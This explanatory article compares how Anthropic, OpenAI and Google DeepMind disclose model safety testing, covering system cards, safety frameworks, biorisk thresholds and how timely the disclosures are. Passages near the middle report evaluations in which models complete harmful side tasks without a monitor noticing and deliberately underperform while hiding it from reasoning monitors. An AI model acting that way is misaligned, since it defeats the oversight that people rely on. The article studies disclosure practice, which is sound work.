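# Anthropic's Transparency Hub compared with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety disclosure pages

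## What are the three companies' disclosure pages, and why do they exist?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop the Claude, GPT and Gemini families of AI models. Each company has public web pages where it reports how it tested those models for safety, what it found and which safeguards it added. Anthropic calls its page the Transparency Hub. OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025 and later a separate site named Deployment safety. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, publishes an index of model cards and, for its most capable models, longer safety reports. The companies write almost all of this material themselves, and they began doing so before any law required it.

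### The documents and their names

Most of the detail is in the documents that a company publishes when it releases a model. Anthropic and OpenAI call theirs system cards, and these describe the tests the company ran, the risks it looked for and the safeguards it chose. Their length varies. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, counted 122 pages in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of its comparison of AI companies. About ten of those pages covered everyday safety tests, and 36 covered tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) is brief and reaches its chapter on health by page 7.

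A model card is a shorter, standard description of a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the format as essential information about a model, including its known limitations and safety performance, which Google may revise as the model changes. The companies use these terms loosely. In 2024 Anthropic still used "model cards" for the documents it now mostly calls system cards, and OpenAI lists a "model card" for an image classifier alongside its system cards.

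A safety framework is a published, company-wide set of rules that states in advance which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks from the most powerful models. It first identifies the capability levels at which such risks could arise. Google then tests for those levels throughout a model's life and prepares safeguards for when a model reaches one.

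Such a level is a capability threshold, which Google calls a "critical capability level". Anthropic's current rules for chemical and biological weapons, for example, set two thresholds. A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Anthropic (2026) says on the Hub's model page that it treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities and therefore runs automated filters meant to detect and block requests for that kind of help. Google DeepMind (2025) writes that it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, as part of ordinary development.

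### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Much of their later disclosure stems from the sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which was to publish a report for every significant new model they released to the public. Each report was to include the model's safety evaluations, the limitations that affect its proper use, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Companies could withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

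The promise applies only to models more powerful overall than any already released, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of the frontier at the time. Read literally, it excludes small, cheap models and even a very strong model that is less powerful than a competitor's released model. The companies set no deadline or format for the reports and named nobody to check them.

Google also signed up to a G7 code of conduct after a meeting in Hiroshima in October 2023 (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The code includes a similar pledge to report publicly on what advanced systems can and cannot do.

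The companies made their next large promise at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including all three companies. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, in France in early 2025. The text, available as an unofficial archive copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits them to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. If a company could not bring a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

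The Seoul signatories agreed to be publicly transparent about how they carried out these commitments and to explain how outsiders, such as governments and academics, are involved in assessing risk. They made an exception for disclosures that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The text does not assign anyone outside the company to judge when the exception applies. A company that withholds information from the public on these grounds should still share more detail with trusted parties, such as its home government.

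### How each page began

Anthropic's page started as a way to track such promises. MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* counted 72 of them, made over 16 months. The earliest archived version is dated November 2024, 16 months after the White House commitments of July 2023. In that version, Anthropic (2024) groups its promises under eight agreements, including the White House, G7 and Seoul texts and narrower ones on elections, child sexual abuse and terrorist content. The archived file is dated 19 November 2024, but it describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project that Anthropic launched in February 2025. Someone evidently edited the text without changing the date, so the file is not reliable evidence of what the page contained in its first weeks.

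The wider Transparency Hub followed on 27 February 2025, according to Plushcap's *Company Data Deep Dive*, a third-party index of company blogs. Anthropic created it in part to have one place that would meet the differing documentation demands of many transparency schemes, according to the summary of the launch post in Plushcap's *Introducing Anthropic's Transparency Hub*. That April, Anthropic answered a G7 question about how it classifies risks by referring the reader to a section of the Hub, in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The first report on the Hub had little to do with testing models. C# Corner's *Anthropic Launches Transparency Hub for AI Safety*, a repost of the announcement, lists data on banned accounts, appeals, government requests and reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material.

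OpenAI opened its hub after its safety practices came under scrutiny in spring 2025. It had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April the company revised its Preparedness Framework and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that testers had six months with GPT-4, but some of those working on the newer o3 model had less than a week (Swan, *Safety Versus Profits*).

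OpenAI launched the Safety Evaluations Hub on 14 May 2025. It said it wanted a page it could keep updating, since a system card records a model's results at launch. The timing also fits a response to critics, though OpenAI did not give that as its reason. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) describes four kinds of text-based test: whether a model produces forbidden content, whether users can trick it into doing so, how often it invents facts, and whether it obeys the right instruction when two conflict. OpenAI called the results a "snapshot" and a subset of its evaluations, and advised people to read them together with its system cards and Preparedness Framework assessments. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* pointed out that OpenAI runs the tests and chooses which results to publish, so nobody outside can be sure that the company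 has shared its worst ones.

Google's pages had no comparable launch. In May 2025 Google kept its model cards on a separate site, which listed the Gemini models alongside older and more specialised systems for video, images and medicine. It has since moved the list to Google DeepMind's own site. The frontier safety page developed around the Frontier Safety Framework. Google published the framework's first version on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. Google DeepMind lists three later versions, the newest from April 2026.

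### The pages in late 2026

The Transparency Hub now has three parts. In the copy of 30 November 2026, one of them, Model Report, summarizes each model or pair of models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each summary gives a release date, a few lines on training data and selected test results in plain language. Anthropic calls the summaries condensed and refers readers to the system cards for the complete public results.

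Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* deals with the people who use Claude. The 29 January 2026 version reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. The current page also links to reports on malicious users and to content moderation reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to publish.

The third part, Voluntary Commitments, now covers more than its name suggests. The version of 23 July 2026 includes whistleblowing, electricity prices near data centres and a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). The passages useful for model safety explain how Anthropic's other documents fit together. Besides system cards, the company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it assesses the danger from its models and decides whether development and deployment should continue. It also has a second framework, the Frontier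 Compliance Framework of December 2025, written to comply with SB 53, a Californian law on AI developers, and with other regulation. So some of Anthropic's disclosures are no longer voluntary, though the Responsible Scaling Policy still is.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site is much plainer. The copy of 24 November 2026 has a sentence stating its purpose, a list of eight recent documents and a few links. Four of the documents are addenda or updates to earlier cards, so the full record for a single GPT-6 model can be spread over several files. OpenAI publishes figures on data requests and content moderation on a different page, while Anthropic includes them in its Hub.

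Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, is a catalogue that had more than fifty entries on 23 November 2026, from Gemini to robotics and music models. Each entry had a link, and nearly all had a date. The card for Gemini 4 Argon is dated 13 October 2026. Google puts the detailed results in a separate frontier safety report, titled "Safety and Security Report" for Gemini 4 Argon. In an earlier example, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google uses the extra length to explain how it chose the weapons scenarios it worries about, and it concedes that its estimates of the possible harm are highly uncertain.

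### Three layers of disclosure

These pages and documents fall into three layers, and a fair comparison has to stay within one of them at a time.

| Layer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary page | Model Report on the Transparency Hub | Safety Evaluations Hub, opened May 2025 | Model card |
| Full document for a model | System card | System card and its addenda | Frontier safety report |
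| Company-wide rules and risk assessment | Responsible Scaling Policy, Frontier Compliance Framework, Risk Reports | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |

Google DeepMind describes its model cards as summaries of the fuller safety reports, so they belong in the top row of the table. But when a model has no frontier safety report, its card also has to serve as the full document.

The companies' promises correspond to the lower two rows. In 2023 they promised a report for each major model, and in 2024 they promised frameworks. Neither set of commitments includes a regularly updated summary page, so a company could stop maintaining one without breaking either promise.

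Comparing across rows can make either company seem to disclose less than it does. In the Hub's summary for Claude Opus 4, the section on weapons gives figures for one trial, in which people planning how to acquire a bioweapon scored 63% with the model's help and 25% without it. The system card has 36 pages on catastrophic risks. Anyone who compared the Hub's few paragraphs with an OpenAI system card would conclude that Anthropic discloses very little. OpenAI's hub had no weapons tests at launch, so comparing it with Anthropic's 122-page system card would suggest that OpenAI had never run any, although it had reported such work under its Preparedness Framework.

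Comparing even two summaries from the same company can mislead, because Anthropic features different topics for different models. The summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 features political even-handedness and honesty, while the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 features elections and the model's safety when it acts as an agent. So the lack of an election score for Sonnet 5.5 on the Hub isn't evidence that Anthropic skipped the test. Comparing summaries is still useful for seeing what visitors learn if they never open the longer document, as is probably the case for most of them.

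The full documents are also selective. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of eight release documents from these three companies and Meta, argues that such documents have become how models are held publicly accountable, even where the evidence most important to the release decision stays inside the company.

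## What does each company tell the public about its models?

The Transparency Hub has a table of fields for each model. The entry for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, is typical of the newest ones, and its first half gives little detail. The field for benchmarked capabilities only refers to section 8 of the system card, and the field for acceptable uses links to the Usage Policy. Under "modalities", Anthropic lists text and images as inputs, and text and diagrams as outputs. The architecture field describes training rather than architecture. Anthropic says it trained the model on large, diverse datasets and then trained it further to act on the values in "Claude's constitution", a document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave.

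The training data field lists online sources, public and private datasets, user data, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic gives no amounts and names no dataset. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it says user data may come from feedback, bug reports or people who explicitly allowed its use. For Opus 5.5, it says only "user data", so readers can't tell whether the practice differs or just the wording.

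The entry for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, lists a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, the cloud providers and software frameworks Anthropic used, and the places where customers can get the model. The five newer entries have none of these fields. Of the missing fields, users are most likely to need the cutoff, which is the date after which the model's knowledge becomes unreliable.

### The tests on the Hub change with the model

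The second half of each entry is more informative. Most entries have a section on the catastrophic risks covered by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: weapons, the automation of AI research, and models that act against their developer's intentions. The other tests vary widely.

| Hub entry | Other tests that Anthropic features |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Political even-handedness, honesty |
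| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Elections, safety when the model acts as an agent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Conversations about disordered eating, attempts to leave a restricted computer environment |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Suicide and self-harm, resistance to hidden instructions, honesty |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Hacking, protein design |

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and even they have different tests in their entries.

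Within an entry, Anthropic usually explains a test well and reports some bad results. To test political even-handedness, it gave Sonnet 5.5 1,350 pairs of requests, with each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political sides. Another Claude model then judged whether the two answers were similar in depth and quality. Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% when developers' software called it directly, up from 86.2% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic also reports that, in the same setting, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing views a little less often than Sonnet 5 did, 41.4% of the time against 45.7%.

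When the tests change between entries, a model's weak results can end up in another model's entry. Anthropic tested whether its models could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor noticing. In the Opus 5.5 entry, it reports that the monitor almost always caught the model when it could read the model's reasoning. It gives the result with the reasoning hidden in the Haiku 5.5 entry, as a comparison between the two models. On one test, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time and Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time. Anthropic has reason to feature the first result because its real monitors do read the reasoning, but people who read only the Opus 5.5 entry won't see the 49% figure.

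Opus 5.5 also refused a lower percentage of harmful coding requests, such as requests to write malware, than the much smaller Haiku 5.5 (81.0% compared with 84.3%). Opus's figure is again in Haiku's entry.

Some entries also appear to have been copied hastily. The Fable 5.1 entry has a paragraph about how an older model, Mythos 5, did in "both scenarios", without describing the scenarios. In the Mythos 5.1 entry, a stray "50", probably a page number, appears in the middle of "UC Santa Barbara".

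### OpenAI's four fixed tests

OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub of May 2025 was organized by test rather than by model. Visitors chose one of four kinds of test and compared OpenAI's models on it.

To test for forbidden content, OpenAI used an autograder, a program that scores another model's answers. It checked that the model produced nothing unsafe. It also checked that the model did not refuse harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first check. OpenAI ran a standard set of requests and a harder "challenge" set.

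The jailbreak tests measured whether adversarial prompts could get a model to produce harmful content. One set came from people trying to break the models for OpenAI. The other was StrongReject, an academic benchmark, which OpenAI scored with goodness@0.1. For each forbidden request, this measure counts only the 10% of attack techniques that work best against the model. If 27 of 30 techniques fail completely and three succeed completely, the model's average safety is 90%, but its goodness@0.1 is zero. The lower score is closer to what an attacker experiences, since attackers can keep using whichever technique works.

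OpenAI tested how often its models invent facts using SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, and PersonQA, which asks about people. The models had no web access, and OpenAI reported accuracy and hallucination rate separately. Both numbers can rise if a model guesses more and declines less. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got more factual questions right than Sonnet 5 but also gave slightly more wrong answers.

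The fourth kind tested whether a model obeyed the higher-ranking message when two conflicted. OpenAI wants its models to follow OpenAI's system messages over a developer's messages, and a developer's messages over a user's.

Fixed tests make it hard to hide a decline. If a new model invents more facts than the old one, the two scores appear side by side, and the company can't feature a different topic instead. The drawback is that tests become saturated. Once every model scores near the maximum, the test no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI warned about this on the hub itself, and it later happened. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI's standard forbidden-content tests had become "relatively saturated", so the company built new ones from real conversations that its models had handled badly. OpenAI also dropped two older tests of hidden instructions. GPT-6 Astra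 scored 99.99% on a newer test of the order of authority, so that test is nearly saturated too.

Replacing a saturated test interrupts the record of comparable scores, though. OpenAI cautions in the same card that readers generally shouldn't compare its new scores with those in earlier cards, because the policies, graders and questions have all changed. A fixed set of tests therefore lets readers compare a few generations of models directly before the company has to start a new record.

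The larger gap in the 2025 hub was that its four kinds of test left out both weapons and hacking. OpenAI covered both in its system cards. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, for example, reported that neither model reached OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's short summaries can leave out a major risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra presents the seven "most important things to know" about the launch. The first is that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The list also includes the unflattering point that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it reveals in its written reasoning, which makes monitors that read the reasoning less dependable. Biology isn't among the seven, although OpenAI treats Astra as High in that category. Anthropic's summaries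 of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all include a verdict on biological weapons.

### What Google puts in the card and what it keeps for the report

A Google model card covers a model's limitations, its safety results and the steps the company took to reduce risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says it contains more information than earlier cards about training data, distribution and intended uses, mainly to help developers who build on the model.

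Google DeepMind puts its evidence on severe risks in the frontier safety report. In the report for Gemini 3 Pro, it explains how it sets its critical capability levels. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines each level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than ninety pages long. Its chapters cover weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and most present the threat, the assessment against the critical level, testing by outsiders and a conclusion, in that order. Other chapters cover safeguards, including how well they withstand jailbreaks. Google finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research, but finds no significant acceleration of the whole process.

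Google publishes more about harmful manipulation than OpenAI or Anthropic does. It devotes about 15 pages to the subject, more than the 12 it devotes to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Manipulation isn't one of the three categories that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic gives no verdict on it in the Hub's section on catastrophic risks.

### One risk in three sets of documents

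Biological weapons are a good test of the three approaches because all three companies consider the risk severe and have thresholds for it.

Anthropic and OpenAI classify their models in nearly the same way. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as meeting CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for new ones. OpenAI treats Astra as High, meaning it could meaningfully help novices with known threats. OpenAI found that Astra did not reach Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat or do all the work without human intervention. Both companies describe the lower classification, CB-1 or High, as a precaution. In the Hub entry for Fable 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes the lower threshold.

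Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July 2026 that the company's models, by contrast, had not yet reached the critical level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Her statement came three months before Gemini 4 Argon, so it doesn't settle the result for that model. The verdicts also reveal little on their own, because a company can report "not reached" if its model is weaker, its threshold is higher, or it waits for firmer evidence before declaring a threshold crossed.

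#### The evidence behind the verdicts

OpenAI gives the most numbers. For the High threshold, it used four tests of whether a model can solve practical laboratory problems, and compared the scores with those of human experts. The table shows three of the tests.

| Test | Questions | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes | Expert level used as threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 322 | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
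| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 60 | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |

Astra's safety training leads it to refuse some of the questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether it knew the answer. In the fourth column, OpenAI therefore counts every refusal as a success to get an upper limit on the model's ability. On the last test in the table, this raises Astra's score from about 63% to about 90%, compared with the experts' 80%. OpenAI concludes that Astra passed three of its four thresholds, including the one for this test, which it would have missed on its raw score.

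OpenAI also set the expert level differently for each test. For virology, it used the estimated score of an 80th-percentile expert, based on a study of 36 virologists who averaged 22.1%. For the protocol test, it used the 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists with doctorates. For the last test, it used the most common expert answer to each question, which tends to be a higher standard than a typical individual expert's answers.

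OpenAI ran four tests of biological prediction and design for the Critical threshold, three of them new, and Astra passed none. The company retired two older tests that it thought gave a weaker signal, and published their results one last time. It is also considering retiring two of the tests for the High threshold because they may have become saturated. Saturation is a common problem in this area. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, found that models had quickly saturated most of the public multiple-choice tests.

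Anthropic's Hub entry for Opus 5.5 describes the model's weaknesses but gives no biology scores. Experts who probed the model found that it struggled to produce genuinely new ideas and sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. These findings are useful, and a percentage wouldn't convey them, but the entry omits how many experts took part, how often the errors occurred, and how close the model came to the threshold.

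MCNAIR, an outside group, looked at the same kind of evidence for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic says performs similarly to Opus 5.5 on new weapons. Its *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card* found that Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on the model's failures in sessions with human testers, where it showed poor strategic judgement, weak ideas and badly calibrated advice. Human testing of this kind doesn't saturate the way a quiz does, but it is slow and harder for anyone else to repeat. Anthropic used only automated tests for Haiku 5.5, on the grounds that Haiku is not at the frontier.

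Anthropic also relies heavily on comparisons between its own models. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5. It then concluded that Sonnet 5.5 did not reach the higher threshold because Opus 5.5, a more capable model on most tests, had not reached it. This approach is reasonable and saves a lot of work, but a mistake in assessing the strongest model would carry over to the assessments of the others.

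Google reports assessments of Gemini 4 Argon against two levels in its framework, "critical" and "tracked", along with a set of static tests. Google also includes a section on whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately did badly.

OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. The monitor caught nearly all the deliberate errors made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it hid its abilities in the biology tests. But a low score is now weaker evidence of safety than it was a year ago, and I consider this the most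 important weakness that any of the three companies admits here.

### How outside raters score the disclosures

Two projects rate companies on what they publish, and they look for different things. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores companies separately on each of a long list of specific questions. Many have little to do with dangerous abilities. One is about web crawlers and how site owners can opt out of them. Another is about the five largest sources of user data, from the developer's own products, that went into training. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google scores 0 on that question. The words "user data" in the Hub entry for Opus 5.5 wouldn't answer it either. A company could do well on this index by documenting its data and still publish little about weapons.

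For the July 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven companies' reporting on their leading models. It rated Anthropic's biology and chemistry section for Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations and comparisons with humans and other AI models. It rated Google's section for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed.

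The institute also looked for human uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial for only one of the seven companies, Anthropic. It is the bioweapon-planning trial that the Hub summarizes for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write their plans. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. This is more direct evidence than a quiz because it measures what people achieve with the model, but with groups this small, one or two unusually able participants could shift the result.

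These ratings describe models the companies have since replaced. OpenAI had no uplift trial in the institute's 2025 comparison, but in the Astra card it cites earlier uplift studies in real laboratories as part of its evidence. The institute's measure also rewards companies for reporting more tests in more detail, which is a fair way to rate disclosure but doesn't show that the tests were good.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has also noticed the difference in detail. In *GPT 5.5*, he called OpenAI's system card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos and Opus 4.7. The complaint fits the GPT-6 Astra card less well, because it has more than forty figures and a long account of how the model can evade OpenAI's monitors.

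## Do the disclosures arrive on time and stay up to date?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published safety documents on the same day as several of their major releases. The record was worse in spring 2025, when Google released its best model weeks before publishing its model card and OpenAI released a model with no system card. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been less reliable at keeping pages current after a release than at publishing on time.

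### Late and missing documents

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. On 2 April, a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Google had tested the model before release and that a report with model cards was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn reported that Google still hadn't published one a week later. The six-page card came out about three weeks after the launch.

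Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He complained that it left out important results, such as those from attempts to get bioweapon instructions out of the model. Google said that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more detailed technical report would follow once the final version was fully available.

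Much of this dispute is about whether a preview counts as a release. Google had labelled the model a "preview" and put some limits on its use. But people could already use it through two Google services, and Google was making it widely available to American college students. People can misuse a model that is this easy to get, whatever it is called, so the "preview" label is a weak reason to delay the safety results.

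Bankston suggested that the delay meant Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until full release. The spokesperson's statement about testing before release contradicts the first explanation, but outsiders couldn't confirm that statement because the missing document should have contained the results.

Google also said it would publish its fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out versions Google had trained further for a special purpose, such as coding or cybersecurity, since they can behave very differently from the original model. A milder form of the problem appears in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, where Google only summarised the results of its frontier safety tests.

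OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. This fits the wording of the 2023 White House commitments, which apply only to models more powerful than any already released. But whether a model is the most powerful yet is a poor guide to its risk. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and had found that GPT-4o posed some risks, though not enough to prevent its release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed the thresholds that GPT-4o had stayed below.

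### When one card covers several models

Some models have no card of their own because the company considers another model's card sufficient. In March 2026 OpenAI faced a complaint that it had done this with GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's card from that generation is *GPT-5.4 Thinking*.

When OpenAI released the next generation, GPT-5.5, it explained why it treats most of that model's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro. Pro is the same underlying model, but it uses more computing power on each question by working on it in parallel. OpenAI tests Pro separately when it thinks the extra computing power could change the risk or the safeguards the model needs.

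The argument is more convincing for some tests than for others. Extra computing power probably won't change whether a model refuses a request for hateful content, but it could well change whether the model solves a hard hacking problem, and a capability threshold depends on the best the model can do. The practice therefore depends on OpenAI choosing the right tests to repeat. *GPT-5.5 The System Card*, a commentary posted on the online forum LessWrong, finds the practice fine in most cases and flags those where the commentator is suspicious.

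OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5* system card also combined models. It deals mainly with two models and includes the tests of the others in an appendix. An appendix is better than a proxy because readers can at least find those results.

### Anthropic's release record

On the Voluntary Commitments page, Anthropic says it publishes a model card, system card or addendum with each new model family, so the promise doesn't clearly cover every model within a family. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, got an addendum to an earlier card but has no summary of its own on the Hub. Anthropic describes it there as an incremental improvement and refers readers to the Opus 4 entry or the addendum.

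Anthropic published on time for its larger releases in 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions is dated 1 September, in both cases the day of release. In April, Anthropic also published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The White House commitments didn't require this card, because they apply to public releases.

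| Model | Release | Safety document | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | Late March 2025 | Model card | About three weeks late |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | OpenAI planned none |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | System card | Same day |
| GPT-5.6, August versions | 6 August 2026 | System card | Same day |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | System card | Same day |
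| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Safety overview | Same day |

### Updates to models already in use

Companies also change models after releasing them, and the original card then describes a model that many people no longer use. OpenAI has a reasonable way of handling this. On 6 August 2026 it changed the models in ChatGPT and published *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a full system card for the new versions.

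The update needed a new card because two different models now had the same name. People who chose GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT got the August version, while those who chose it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, still got the July version. On a test of self-harm conversations, the August version also did significantly worse than the ChatGPT model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the new version with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. Without the new card, the public would probably not have learned of the test result.

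OpenAI also retests older models for comparison. It warns that the older models' scores in a new card may differ slightly from those published at launch, because it uses the latest version of each model. This keeps the comparison current, but readers have to open the newest card to find an older model's latest score.

### What happened to OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub?

OpenAI created the hub to solve that problem and promised to update it "periodically". A surviving copy is dated 14 May 2025, the day of the launch, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its promise.

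OpenAI probably updated the hub at least once after launch. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, an undated third-party tutorial that was online by February 2026, describes a set of tests called Production Benchmarks. The May 2025 copy of the hub mentions only a standard set and a harder "challenge" set for forbidden content. The tutorial doesn't give the date of the last update. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), apparently from October of that year, still lists the hub among the company's transparency measures and links to it.

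By September 2026, OpenAI's main safety page was directing visitors to a "deployment safety hub", according to ConductAtlas, a service that records changes to companies' online policies. This hub is the Deployment safety site, where OpenAI says it covers how deployed models perform in evaluations. The old hub had a similar purpose, so the new site seems to have taken over its role. OpenAI doesn't mention the old hub on the new site's front page, and it is unclear whether the company formally retired it.

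OpenAI's old hub showed several models' scores together. On the new site, anyone who wants to follow a score across generations has to open several cards and check whether OpenAI changed the test in between. But the new site is better at recording small updates. In the copy of 24 November 2026, its list of documents includes two about changes made to GPT-6 models in October.

Older cards have also become slightly harder to find. On 5 September 2026 OpenAI removed several system cards from the list on its main safety page and added a "Load more" button, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026). ConductAtlas rated the change low in severity, which seems right if the button brings the cards back.

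### How current is the Transparency Hub?

Anthropic can update its model summaries quickly. The Model Report is dated 2 October 2026 and includes Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released that month. If the date is right, the summary was up within about a day of the release.

Anthropic was slower with its next major model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the two models on 9 November. The 30 November copy of the Model Report still had its October date and didn't include Fable 5.2 among the recent models at the top. The safety results were available elsewhere, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page refers readers to an accompanying system card. But readers who rely on the plain-language summary went three weeks without one for a model that Anthropic had made available to all users.

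Older entries can also be out of date. In its July 2026 entry for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls the model's alignment risk (the risk that it behaves in ways Anthropic didn't intend) "very low". In August Anthropic raised its estimate to "low", because newly disclosed incidents in cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain. The entries for newer models explain the change, but on 30 November the entries for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 still had the old wording. Someone who looks up only one of those two models would see a lower estimate than Anthropic's current one.

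Anthropic edits old entries for some purposes, such as marking Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as retired. But it seems to treat the safety findings as a record of what it believed at release. That would be fine if each entry had its own date and a note about later changes, but the entries give only the release month, and the single date at the top of the page applies to all of them.

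Google avoids part of this problem by using its model card as both the summary and the document it publishes for a release, so it has no second page to keep current.

#### The figures on banned accounts

Anthropic's most regular disclosure has been its enforcement data, which it publishes every six months. Earlier figures remain available through links to archived pages.

| Period | Banned accounts | Date on the page | Days after the period ended |
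|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 27 February 2025 | 58 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 7 August 2025 | 38 |
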